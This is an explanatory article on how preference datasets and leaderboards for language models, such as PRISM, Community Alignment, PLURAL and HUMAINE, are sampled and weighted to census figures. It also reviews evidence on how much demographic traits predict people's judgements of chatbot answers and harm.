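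Under random sampling, reducing the American sample from 297 people to 230 would raise the margin of error from 5.7 points to 6.5. The researchers also warn that a smaller sample may represent the population less well on unmeasured traits. They suggest that future projects recruit more people and also match on education, income or politics.

The corrected samples contain 473 of PRISM's 1,500 participants, so a developer who trains on the whole dataset is combining different sampling designs. Nearly half the participants live in two countries, and the full dataset does not represent the population of either country or of the world.

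### Two samples in Community Alignment

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, by researchers mostly at Meta, describes two easily confused samples, both covering the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The first took part in a survey about which answers people prefer. The second supplied the data for Community Alignment, a public preference dataset that developers can use for training.

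| | Survey | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 15,000 | 3,603 |
| Recruited through | YouGov | A data-labelling platform |
| Matched on | Age, gender, education and region, plus race in the United States | Age, gender and ethnicity, for 2,215 of the annotators |
| Task | Choose among four answers to each of 20 set prompts | Choose among four answers in longer conversations, partly on prompts of their own |
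| Typical contribution | 20 choices | 67 comparisons |

The survey is the more representative of the two, but it covers only 60 prompts, and each participant saw a third of them. It has 3,000 participants in each of the five countries, so India counts as much as Italy, and an average across all 15,000 does not describe the countries' combined population.

The annotators for Community Alignment worked more like a developer's regular contractors. They completed training and attention tests, and staff audited the explanations they wrote for their choices. They earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education, which was several times what PRISM paid. The typical annotator made more than three times as many comparisons as the typical PRISM participant.

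The subsets matched on age, gender and ethnicity leave out about 39% of the annotators. A developer can train on everyone's comparisons or only on those from the matched group, which leaves less data.

The researchers reserve "representative" for the survey and call these subsets "balanced" because they matched the subsets on fewer traits. "Balanced" here does not mean that every group has equal numbers. They also call PRISM's 473 census-matched participants balanced. Because the labels vary, anyone comparing datasets has to check which traits each dataset's researchers matched, and to what figures.

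### Representative people, synthetic preferences

Recruiting a good sample in dozens of countries is expensive, and online panels barely reach some of them. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from people already interviewed for the Integrated Values Survey, which combines two long-running surveys of people's values and has nationally representative samples from 92 countries. The interviewers worked face to face, so the survey can include people who would never join an online panel.

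For the first release, the researchers drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, in proportion to each country's mix of sex, age and education. They kept the 41 of the survey's 59 question groups that ask what people ought to do, and dropped questions about personal habits or the state of the world. They then gave a language model each respondent's demographic profile and answers to one group of questions. The model wrote five short scenarios, each with a request to a chatbot, an answer the respondent should prefer and one the respondent should reject. A model then expanded the answers to resemble those of a real assistant. This produced about 500,000 synthetic preferences.

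Suppose a respondent told an interviewer that children should learn obedience. The model might write a request from a parent whose son argues about bedtime, a preferred answer that recommends firm rules, and a rejected answer that recommends negotiation. The respondent never saw either answer. She may value obedience but still find the first preachy, or think the second would work better with this child.

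The respondents and their survey answers are representative of each country, but a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points even with random selection. The prompts were not sampled from questions people asked, and no respondent made the recorded choices. The data also contain no human judgements about how long, friendly or cautious an answer should be.

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether national differences survived the conversion from survey answers to synthetic preferences. A simple classifier could identify which of five countries a respondent came from with 89% accuracy using the original answers and 78% using the synthetic preferences, compared with 20% by chance, so much of the difference between countries remains. The test does not show whether respondents would choose the answers the model assigned to them. Researchers could check this by having a new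 sample answer the survey questions and then choose between the synthetic answers.

The researchers recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan through Prolific for their human evaluation. Because nationally representative groups are hard to obtain at that scale, they asked participants which of two answers was more typical of their country's values, not which one they preferred. They could not run the evaluation in Malaysia or Zimbabwe, where Prolific had too few participants.

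## Weighting answers to census figures, and the selection that weights cannot remove

A researcher whose sample contains too many young people can recruit more older people, drop some of the young ones, or weight the older participants' answers more heavily. PRISM's researchers dropped people, which left them with smaller samples. Weighting keeps every participant and needs no new recruitment, but it makes the results less precise and can only correct for traits the researcher has measured.

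### Post-stratification

In post-stratification, the researcher sorts participants into groups after collecting the data and gives everyone in a group the same weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

Suppose 1,000 people choose between answers A and B. Young people make up 60% of the sample but 30% of the census population.

| | People | Census share | Weight | Prefer A |
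|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 600 | 30% | 0.5 | 70% |
| Older | 400 | 70% | 1.75 | 40% |

If everyone counts equally, 58% prefer A. With the weights, 49% do (0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 40%), so the majority now prefers the other answer.

A developer can use the same weights in training by multiplying each comparison's contribution to the reward model's error by the annotator's weight. In this example, the best-fitting gap between the two scores falls from +0.32 to −0.04, so the reward model scores the two answers almost equally. The developer also has to adjust for how many comparisons each person made. Dividing each person's weight by that number stops an annotator who made 200 comparisons from counting 20 times as much as one who made 10.

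### What the weights cost

Weighting makes an estimate less precise because it relies more heavily on fewer people. The statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,375, so the effective size is 1,000² / 1,375, or about 727. The margin of error rises from 3.1 points to 3.6. Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers, as Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) explain in *balance*, a guide to Meta's weighting software. Here older people have larger weights and different preferences, so 727 is only an approximation.

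A few large weights can make an estimate unstable. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the population but only 2 of the 1,000 participants. Each of them gets a weight of 10, and the effective sample size falls to about 860 even if everyone else's weights are equal. If one of the two changes their answer, the overall result moves by one percentage point. Researchers often cap extreme weights, which makes the estimate steadier but restores some of the original imbalance.

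Balanced samples deliberately over-represent small groups, so weighting them to census figures reduces their effective size. In the earlier balanced sample of 300, a minority with 10% of the population filled half the places, so its members need weights of 0.2 and everyone else needs 1.8. The effective size is then about 183.

### Raking and multilevel regression

Post-stratification requires the census count for each combination of traits, and enough participants in each. Raking requires only the census totals for each trait. The researcher weights the sample to match the census on age, then adjusts those weights to match it on education. The second step disturbs the match on age, so the researcher repeats both steps until the weights stop changing much.

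Suppose the census population is 30% young and 35% graduates. The table shows how many people each group counts for as the weights change.

| | Unweighted | After matching age | After matching education | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young graduates | 400 | 200 | 127 | 139 |
| Young non-graduates | 200 | 100 | 144 | 161 |
| Older graduates | 200 | 350 | 223 | 211 |
| Older non-graduates | 200 | 350 | 506 | 489 |

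The final column has the right totals of 300 young people and 350 graduates. But raking does not use the census figure for young graduates, so it may get that number wrong. If young graduates make up 9% of the population, they get over 50% more weight than they should. Sarig and colleagues therefore advise against using raked weights to study a subgroup when the researcher knows the full breakdown.

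Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) uses predictions in place of each group's raw average. The researcher first fits a statistical model that predicts the answer from traits such as age, ethnicity and education. The model then adjusts the result for each group towards the prediction, and the adjustment is larger for smaller groups. In a simple version:

group's estimate = (n × observed share + k × predicted share) / (n + k)

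Here n is the number of participants in the group. The model estimates k from the data, and k is larger when groups differ little from the model's predictions. Suppose k is 20 and the model predicts that half of a group will prefer A. If the group has four members and all choose A, the estimate is 58%. If it has 400 members and all choose A, the estimate is 98%. Finally, the researcher averages the estimates for all groups, weighting each estimate by the group's census population.

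MRP can produce an estimate even for a group with no participants. Weighting could not have filled PRISM's empty cell for Asian women aged 45 to 54, because there were no answers to weight. A model could predict their answers from those of Asian participants, women and people of that age, but nobody could check the prediction against real answers from the group.

The Pew Research Center study *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) found that the choice of traits to adjust for mattered more than the statistical method. *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* (2018), a blog post in reply, mostly agrees but adds that complex methods such as MRP are useful because they let researchers adjust for more traits.

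MRP needs a separate model for every survey question. This is a serious obstacle for preference data because each prompt is in effect a new question. One way around it is to estimate a quantity that applies across prompts, such as how good each chatbot is.

### HUMAINE, a leaderboard weighted to the census

HUMAINE is a public ranking of language models run by Prolific, the company that supplied PRISM's participants. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, ICLR 2026) reports on 23,404 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, who compared 28 models.

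Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, the participant picked an overall winner or declared a tie. They did the same for four qualities: task performance; communication style; how smoothly the conversation flowed; and trust, ethics and safety. The median task took about 15 minutes, and the pay was £9 an hour.

The researchers recruited from 22 overlapping groups, or strata. In each country they used three age groups and four ethnic groups, plus three political affiliations in the United States and five in the United Kingdom. They aimed for about 1,000 participants per stratum, so the sample is balanced across strata and needs weights to describe either country's population. A young Hispanic Democrat could take part three times, once for each stratum.

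To turn the choices into a ranking, Petrova and colleagues used a hierarchical Bradley-Terry-Davidson model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to allow for ties and for differences between groups. For a given participant, model A's advantage over model B is:

η = (θA − θB) + (uA − uB) / √3

Here θ is a model's general skill, and u is the sum of three adjustments, for the participant's age group, ethnicity and politics. The chances of the three outcomes are proportional to these quantities:

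A wins : tie : B wins = e^η : ν : e^−η

The number ν reflects how readily people declare a tie. If ν is 0.22, evenly matched models tie 10% of the time. If A has an advantage of 0.4, it wins 63% of comparisons, loses 28% and ties 9%. "Hierarchical" means that the adjustments for each trait share a scale, which the statistical model estimates from the data. When age groups barely differ, the scale is small and the age adjustments shrink towards zero.

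Census weighting comes last. For each trait, the researchers average a model's adjustments according to the groups' shares of the population, then add the results to its general skill:

population skill = θ + (average age adjustment + average ethnicity adjustment + average politics adjustment) / √3

This resembles MRP, because it uses a multilevel model to estimate the group differences and then combines them using census shares. But like raking, it treats each trait separately. An AI model that appealed only to older Conservatives would be rated as somewhat more popular among all older people and all Conservatives. Petrova and colleagues checked for such combined effects in how often people declared ties. In the United States, age and politics acted almost independently. In the United Kingdom, combinations of politics and ethnicity accounted for half the variation in tie rates between those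 groups, although one combination, Black supporters of Reform UK, had only 26 observations.

### What HUMAINE found

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. A DeepSeek model was second, followed by a group that included Mistral's Magistral Medium and xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 3. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate.

Age divided participants more than ethnicity or politics did. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Ranks exaggerate small differences, because a slight change in score can move a model several places when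 scores are close together.

Participants also chose their own topics, so part of the age gap could come from what people asked. If older participants asked about health more often than younger ones did, a model that was better at medical questions would rank higher with them even if both groups preferred the same kinds of answers.

| Question | Share of ties |
|---|---|
| Overall winner, all participants | 10% |
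| Overall winner, aged 18–34 | 9.7% |
| Overall winner, aged 55 or over | 12.5% |
| Task performance, aged 18–34 | 32% |
| Task performance, aged 55 or over | 39% |
| Trust, ethics and safety, all participants | 65% |

The high tie rate for trust and safety may mean that the models were equally safe, or that most conversations gave people no chance to judge, as when someone asks two chatbots for a pasta recipe.

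Models also ranked differently on different qualities. Grok 3 came second for task performance but eighth for communication style, while Magistral Medium came second for smooth conversation and twelfth for trust and safety. (The paper contradicts itself about communication style, putting Gemini first in one passage and DeepSeek's model first in another.)

The number of separate people may be lower than 23,404. An earlier abstract of *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* reports 21,352 participants, but Prolific's *HUMAINE*, the post that launched the leaderboard, gives 21,352 as the number of completed feedback forms. If 23,404 is also a count of forms, it counts repeat participants more than once, and the sample carries less information than its size suggests.

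An update, Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, covers 51 models and data up to June 2026. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship ranked three to four places higher in the United States than in the United Kingdom, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places lower. Prolific also says that demographic traits explain only about 1% of how people judge, but that figure concerns things like how much people wrote in their comments, not which model they chose. Even if it applied to choices, it would be consistent with these differences in rank. If 55% of one country and 45% of another preferred a model, nationality would explain just 1% of the variation between individuals, but the model's rank could differ a lot between the two countries.

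The update also found that participants were somewhat more likely to pick the more flattering answer, even after Prolific allowed for how good each model was overall. The odds of winning rose by about 12% for each standard deviation of extra flattery, as scored by a language model, compared with 28% for substance. Census weights would not remove this preference for flattery, and if every group likes flattery about equally, they would not change its influence.

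### Did the census weights change the ranking?

Petrova and colleagues publish no unweighted ranking, so readers can't see how much the weights changed the overall order. They did release the judgements, so another researcher could calculate one. Comparing the weighted and unweighted rankings would still not show the errors that come from using a convenience pool, because the unweighted data come from a balanced sample. The launch post says that group differences were "not large enough to fundamentally alter the top-level rankings", which suggests that the weights had little effect at the top.

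A rough calculation suggests the same for age. In the census estimates that *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* uses, 29% of American adults are aged 18 to 34, 33% are 35 to 54 and 38% are 55 or over, which is already close to the equal thirds of a balanced sample. Suppose a model's skill adjustment is +0.3 for the youngest group, zero for the middle group and −0.3 for the oldest. Against an equally skilled rival, it would take 58% of the points among the youngest participants and 42% among the oldest, counting a tie as half a point for each side. Weighting by the census shares would lower its overall share of the points by less than one percentage point. Large disagreements between age groups can therefore leave the overall ranking almost unchanged.

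Ethnic groups differ much more in size, so weighting by ethnicity could matter more, but ethnicity also shifted ranks the least. The effect of the political weights is harder to judge. Mercer and colleagues note that no American government survey measures party identification, and Petrova and colleagues do not name the source of their party shares. Petrova and colleagues also did not weight by gender or education, and suggest adding both in future work.

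All three authors work for Prolific, which sells the kind of sample their paper recommends. Prolific advertises "human feedback from representative populations" to companies that train AI models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that demographic differences matter. Its later report that demographics explain little about individuals goes against that interest, which makes the report somewhat more credible. But a comparison of the released data by researchers with no stake in the result would be more convincing than either the paper or the report.

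### People who join and people who don't

A more basic problem is that HUMAINE's weights, like YouGov's matching, work only if people who join an online panel answer the same way as people with the same traits who don't join.

In the earlier example, the weights correct the share of older people but do not change which older people took part. Among the older participants, 40% prefer A. If only 30% of all older people do, because A is less popular among those who never join online panels, the true population share is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 30, or 42%. The weighted figure of 49% is closer to this than the raw 58%, but it is still 7 points too high, which is more than its 3.6-point margin of error.

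Weighting can also make an estimate worse. If 60% of all older people prefer A, the true overall share is 63%. The raw figure is then 5 points too low and the weighted figure 14 points too low, because the weights increase the influence of unusual older respondents. Mercer and colleagues cite two earlier studies of online samples in which demographic weighting often barely reduced bias and sometimes increased it.

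Sarig and colleagues set out two conditions for weighting to work. Among people with the same measured traits, the chance of taking part must not depend on how they would answer. Every member of the population must also have some chance of taking part, which rules out an online survey if the population includes people who never go online.

The *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, failed the first condition in 1936. It sent a presidential election poll to 10 million people, received about 2.4 million replies and predicted a decisive win for Alf Landon. Franklin Roosevelt won with 62% of the vote. The magazine had drawn its names from readers, telephone lists and club memberships, which left out many poorer voters. But later research, which Sarig and colleagues summarise, suggests the main problem was that people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were keener to reply. Weighting the replies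 by income would not have fixed this, because those people would still have been overrepresented among voters with the same income.

### How a tiny correlation becomes a large error

In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an identity that links the error in a sample's average to three quantities:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The correlation between taking part and the answer is ρ, the share of the population that takes part is f, and the standard deviation of the answer across the population is σ. For a question that splits people 50/50, σ is 0.5.

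To derive the identity, let R be 1 for each person who takes part and 0 for everyone else. The difference between the participants' average answer and the population's is the covariance of R with the answer, divided by f. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so the covariance is ρσ√(f(1 − f)), and dividing by f gives the formula.

Suppose 1,000 people take part from a population of 250 million. Then f is 0.000004 and the square root is about 500. With a correlation of just 0.0002, the error is 0.0002 × 500 × 0.5, or 5 percentage points. For this question, a random sample of about 100 people would typically be as accurate as these 1,000 participants.

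The correlation is only 0.0002 mainly because almost nobody takes part. With an error of 5 points, 550 of the 1,000 participants prefer A although the population is evenly divided, so people who prefer A were 22% more likely to take part than people who prefer B. This could easily happen if A appeals to people who enjoy using chatbots and a study about chatbots attracts the same people.

Recruiting more people from the same biased pool would leave the error at about 5 points. Kish's effective sample size does not reflect this bias, because it measures only the precision lost through unequal weights. A sample of 1,000 people with equal weights has a Kish effective size of 1,000, even if its error is as large as that of a random sample of 100.

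Weighting helps to the extent that the measured traits account for the correlation between joining and preferring A. If young people are more likely both to join and to prefer A, weighting by age corrects for that, but not for any link between joining and preferring A among people of the same age.

### Testing online panels against known answers

Nobody can calculate Meng's correlation from a sample alone, because it depends on the answers of people who did not take part. Researchers can instead ask questions whose population-wide answers are known from government records or large official surveys, such as how many people smoke or receive unemployment benefits.

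Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023) compares three opt-in samples, whose members had volunteered online, with three panels recruited from randomly chosen addresses. The surveys, conducted in 2021, covered 29,937 American adults, about 5,000 in each sample. The companies supplying the opt-in samples used quotas for age by gender, ethnicity and education, and Pew applied the same weighting procedure to all six samples. Pew measured errors on 28 variables, such as smoking status, which had 77 answer categories in all, and averaged the size of the errors across each variable's categories.

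| Average error, in percentage points | Opt-in samples | Probability panels |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 11.2 | 3.6 |
| Hispanic adults | 10.8 | 3.6 |

The figures for the two subgroups use 25 of the 28 variables. These figures matter for preference data because a developer might recruit more people from these groups or give their answers more weight. Pew attributes much of the error to people who answered "yes" whatever the question, so unequal selection is not the only cause.

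All three probability panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while the opt-in samples came within about 3 points. People who are interested in politics can still accept random invitations more often than others, and weighting did not remove the error, even though Pew's weights included voter registration and volunteering.

In guidance that Langer (2026) quotes, the American Association for Public Opinion Research advises against claiming "representativeness" for volunteer online panels and calls margins of sampling error for them misleading. By this standard, a developer that recruits through Prolific or a similar company can report that its sample matches the census on age, sex and ethnicity. It should not describe the preferences it measures as those of the public, with a margin of error of 3 points, unless it has other evidence that participants answer as other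 people do.

### Which extra traits helped

Mercer and colleagues tested whether better weighting could correct opt-in samples. In 2016 they collected more than 30,000 interviews through three companies, all using the same demographic quotas. They drew thousands of smaller samples of 2,000 to 8,000 people and weighted each in several ways. The methods included raking, matching, and propensity weighting, which gives more weight to people whose traits make them unlikely to appear in the sample.

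One set of weights used only age, sex, ethnicity, education and region, while the other added voter registration, party, ideology and whether someone was an evangelical Christian. Across 24 questions with known answers, the average bias was 8.4 points before weighting, and no weighting procedure brought it below 6.

Adding the political traits reduced the average bias by 1.4 points more than demographics alone. Replacing raking with a more complex method never improved the results by more than 0.3 points. With raking on both sets of traits, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 people reduced the margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the bias stayed at 6.3 points.

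The benefit depended on the subject. For questions about political engagement, demographic weighting reduced the bias from 22.3 points to 19.4, and adding the political traits reduced it to 10.6. The same traits made little difference to questions about family and slightly worsened the results for personal finance. The traits that work best for weighting an election poll may therefore be unsuitable for weighting preferences between chatbot answers.

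In surveys of AI preferences, prior use of AI is an obvious candidate for the kind of selection that census weights cannot remove. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* compares two samples of Americans who took the same survey in late 2024, one of 1,510 people through Prolific's representative option and one of 1,099 through Ipsos and other panels. In the Prolific sample, 64% had talked with a robot or an AI, compared with 29% in the Ipsos sample.

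Suppose that 60% of people who have talked to an AI and 45% of those who have not prefer answer A. A sample with Prolific's mix of the two groups would show about 55% support for A, and one with the Ipsos mix about 49%. If the Ipsos mix were closer to the public's, weighting the Prolific sample by prior use would remove an error of more than 5 points that remained even though both samples matched the census on age and sex.

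But the same survey gives reason to doubt that prior use would be enough. After census weighting, the two samples' answers still differed significantly on 82% of the survey items. For example, 57% of the Prolific sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, against 66% of the Ipsos sample. Most of the difference came from something the researchers had not measured. Differences in exposure to AI helped explain why the Ipsos sample saw more of a threat from AI, but adjusting for them would have widened the gap on most other measures.

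The Ipsos sample also relied on quotas, so the comparison cannot show which set of answers was closer to the public's. It is also limited as evidence about preference data, because people's views on sentient AI may have little to do with how long they like a chatbot's replies to be.

Other traits may be worth adding to the weights. In an earlier Pew study of nine opt-in samples, the most accurate one used weights that included party, ideology, voter registration and how often people went online. A developer could add trust in technology companies, or the number of paid surveys someone completes in a month, since a person who reads chatbot answers for money may have less patience with long ones.

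Each extra trait needs a reliable figure for the whole population, which the census does not provide for AI use. The developer would have to get it from a probability survey and update it regularly, because a 2024 figure for chatbot use would already be too low. Raking needs only the overall share of people who use chatbots, but some other methods need complete records. For these, Mercer and colleagues built an artificial population by using a statistical model to add traits measured in other surveys to census records.

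A developer could also test the weights by putting a few dozen of the same comparisons to a probability panel, whose members are recruited at random. If the weighted volunteers chose A 55% of the time and the panel members chose it 48% of the time, the 7-point difference would estimate the bias that remained after weighting. The panel would have to be large enough to distinguish that bias from chance. With 1,000 people in each group and equal weights, chance could produce a gap of about 4 points on a single comparison.

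## How much demographic traits tell us about preferences

Matching a pool to the population on a trait corrects the average preference by the gap between the two groups' preferences multiplied by the error in either group's share of the pool. Even a small gap can therefore matter. Suppose 55% of older people and 45% of younger people prefer answer A, and each group makes up half the population. A pool that is 80% older will show 53% support for A, which is enough to make a reward model favour A although the population is evenly divided.

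Age is still a weak predictor of what any one person wants. Someone who guesses that every older person prefers A and every younger person prefers B will be right 55% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. Statisticians often express this as the share of variance explained, which is the variance between the groups' averages divided by the total variance. Each group's average is 5 percentage points from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.05², or 0.0025. The total variance for an evenly split question is 0.25, so age explains 1% of it.

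With two equal groups and an evenly split question, the share of variance explained is the square of the gap between the groups, while the error in the average is proportional to the gap itself. A small gap therefore explains almost none of the variance but can still cause a noticeable error in the average.

| Gap between the groups | Correct guesses about individuals | Variance explained | Error from an 80/20 pool |
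|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 51% | 0.04% | 0.6 points |
| 10 points | 55% | 1% | 3 points |
| 20 points | 60% | 4% | 6 points |
| 40 points | 70% | 16% | 12 points |

A trait can therefore be nearly useless for predicting individuals and still worth matching.

The ecological fallacy is the reverse mistake of assuming that individuals resemble their group's average. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of female annotators, whose average behaviour does not necessarily explain what any particular woman will do.

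### Group differences in judgements of harm

Much of the evidence that groups differ comes from studies of safety. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans read the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. For each conversation, the raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" marked the conversation as unsafe. After the researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work, the remaining 104 marked 33% of conversations as unsafe on average, and they often disagreed with one another.

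DICES shows that ethnic groups differ in how much their members agree with one another. Latino raters agreed most on one measure and white raters on two others. But agreement within a group does not show how likely its members are to rate conversations as unsafe. Every member of two groups could mark a third of conversations as unsafe, with one group's members all choosing the same third and the other's choosing different ones.

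In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) used demographic traits to predict the ratings in five datasets. The link between traits and ratings was weakest in DICES, a set of conversations rated for safety. Google's safety experts also labeled these conversations, and their label differed from the raters' majority on 34% of them, nearly always because the experts chose "unsafe". Demographic quotas would not settle whether a developer should follow the raters or the experts.

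DIVE, a later Google dataset, gives clearer figures. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited raters through Prolific in 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups. The main analysis covers 637 people. Each rated about 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images, together with their prompts, on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful".

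The researchers report how likely a rater from one group is to give a higher score than a rater from another. On a yes-or-no question, if ties count as half, a probability of 0.55 means the groups' shares of "yes" answers differ by 10 percentage points. The last two columns below use this conversion.

| Comparison | Chance that the first group rates harm higher | Equivalent gap | Error from an 80/20 pool |
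|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.55 | 10 points | 3 points |
| Black and white raters | 0.57 | 14 points | 4.2 points |
| Aged 18–27 and 44 or over | 0.503 | 0.6 points | 0.2 points |

All three differences were statistically significant. The age difference is too small to matter, but the other two could shift an average noticeably. For example, Black people's share of LaMDA's raters was about 15 percentage points too high. If everyone else judged as DIVE's white raters did, this would raise the measured rate of harm by about 2 points.

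A small shift can also change whether a particular image is flagged as unsafe. Rastogi and colleagues simulated pairs of five-rater panels, one drawn from a single demographic group and the other from everyone else, and counted the images that only one panel would usually flag. Of the 450 images chosen for possible bias, the Black, Latino and South Asian panels each flagged 24 to 28 that the other panel passed, or about one in 17.

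Groups probably differ less than this on ordinary content. The researchers favoured images on which earlier raters had been evenly split, and groups cannot differ much on an image that nearly everyone finds harmless. The wording of the question also mattered. The figures above come from asking raters how harmful they themselves found an image. When the researchers asked how harmful other people would find it, the probability fell from 0.55 to 0.52 for women and men, and from 0.57 to 0.53 for Black and white raters.

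Combinations of traits sometimes mattered more than single traits. Rastogi and colleagues divided raters' agreement with others in their group by their agreement with people outside it. The ratio was 1.04 for the youngest raters as a whole but about 1.4 for young Black raters. This is a reason to set quotas for combinations of traits rather than for each trait separately.

### Different people raise different topics

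Traits can also influence what people ask a chatbot. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, participants chose their own subjects. The researchers used software to sort 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics, and the rest did not fit any topic. They then estimated how gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion changed the chance that someone would raise each topic, after allowing for whether the instructions had asked for something controversial.

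Of the resulting coefficients, 11% were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. That percentage does not measure how large the differences were. Older participants raised elections and travel more often than younger ones, and women and non-binary people discussed gender more often than men. Americans asked about abortion more than participants from any other region.

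If a pool has too few older people, the reward model may therefore be trained on too few questions about elections and too few older people's opinions of the answers. Weighting older annotators more heavily would correct both proportions, but it would not add election questions that nobody asked.

Participants from different demographic groups in PRISM mostly raised the same topics. Among small clusters of near-identical prompts, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would produce. One cluster, on whether God exists, contained seven religious and seven irreligious participants. Participants who asked the same thing still preferred different answers, so the choice of topic cannot account for all the disagreement in the dataset.

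### Why traits predict individuals poorly

Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether demographic information improves predictions of how individual annotators label toxic comments. They started with models that predict each annotator's label separately instead of a single majority label, then added components for each demographic group. The added components did not significantly improve the predictions.

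One possible reason is that the models had already learned how individual annotators tend to rate. Once a model has learned that a particular woman rarely calls anything toxic, her gender adds little to its predictions. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much demographic traits add to a person's rating record than of how much women's and men's average ratings differ.

*Beyond Demographics* (2025), a follow-up by Orlikowski and others, trained large language models to predict people's reactions to text. Supplying the annotators' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve the predictions, but training on each person's own earlier annotations helped considerably. Someone who was not offended by 20 crude jokes will probably not be offended by the next one, whatever their age. For a chatbot that adapts to each user, past choices therefore predict preferences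 much better than a demographic profile does.

The design of the predictive model also matters. Xu and colleagues built one that sends each judgement to different sub-networks according to the annotator's traits. On a toxicity dataset with more than 17,000 annotators, it made smaller errors than the models it was compared with for every demographic group. On DICES, where traits predicted little, a standard language model did better. Their model also learned about individual annotators, so demographics alone cannot explain its success. Still, the toxicity result suggests that some of the earlier failures came from models that made poor use of demographic information.

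These results put a rough limit on how large the gaps between groups can be. If groups typically differed by 40 points, demographic traits would explain about 16% of the variance, and researchers would have easily detected the improvement in prediction. A test of prediction could easily miss gaps of 5 or 10 points, though they could still bias the average of an unrepresentative pool.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a study of everyday advice, found small gaps even between the averages of demographic groups. The researchers showed 550 raters short dilemmas and asked which of two actions was preferable, with ten people judging each of the 2,262 dilemmas. In one, someone had five minutes left to buy a cheap trip to Iceland but had not yet checked their savings, and all the raters who saw it preferred waiting. The researchers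 recorded whether each choice expressed empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness or control of one's emotions.

Taubenfeld and colleagues describe the results as consistent across age, gender and nationality. Men and women differed by no more than 2 points on any of the four traits. The largest gap between groups of reasonable size was 6 points, with people aged 18 to 34 choosing the empathetic action 47% of the time and those aged 45 to 54 choosing it 41%. If a pool were split 80/20 between those two age groups instead of 50/50, its average would be off by only 1.8 points. The raters came mostly from the United States and England, so the study provides little evidence about wider cultural differences.

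These averages could also hide disagreements that cancel out. Suppose younger people favour confronting a dishonest colleague but not a rude neighbour, and older people favour the opposite. Both groups would look equally assertive overall, but reward models trained separately on each group would learn different advice. Comparing groups within each dilemma would expose this, but each dilemma had ten raters, and only one or two were from the youngest group.

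These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measured different things. DIVE measured gaps between groups on images chosen because people disagreed about them, Taubenfeld and colleagues averaged over thousands of mostly private dilemmas, and Orlikowski and colleagues tried to predict individuals' answers. For census matching, the most useful figure is the gap between groups on the kind of question the developer plans to ask, since a gap measured on offensive images is a poor guide to how much groups differ in the way they want a chatbot to explain a tax form.

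### Which traits to match instead

A standard representative sample does not always match the population on the traits that divide people most. In *Whose Preferences?* (2024), Lerner, Ash and colleagues asked 1,000 people recruited through Mechanical Turk and Prolific about fairness in content moderation. Each participant saw 20 pairs of similar, often toxic comments about different groups, such as two religions, and said whether it would be unfair to delete only one of them. The researchers had again selected pairs on which people disagreed.

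Gender made almost no difference to participants' own opinions, and the difference between white and non-white participants was not statistically significant. Education, age and politics had clearer effects. People whose education ended with high school were less likely than graduates to accept different treatment for the two comments (odds ratio 0.79, a gap of at most about 6 percentage points). Political independents were also less likely to accept it than Democrats (odds ratio 0.81), while Republicans did not differ significantly from Democrats.

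For this question, Prolific's standard sample would correct for age but not for education or politics. Graduates were over-represented by 31 points among Anthropic's general workers. With a 6-point gap between graduates and non-graduates, that alone would shift the result by nearly 2 points. In HUMAINE's chatbot comparisons, however, age divided people more than politics did.

A developer could choose which traits to match to the census by running a small pilot and, for each trait, multiplying the gap in preferences between groups by the error in the groups' shares of the sample. The pilot would have to use the developer's own prompts and include enough people to measure the gaps, since a gap of 10 points between two groups of 50 people could easily arise by chance.

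People's values may predict their preferences better than demographic traits do, because values are closer to the reasons people give for liking an answer. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, cite earlier research in which raters' values predicted their judgements better than demographic labels did. Rastogi and colleagues suggest testing profiles of people's values in future work.

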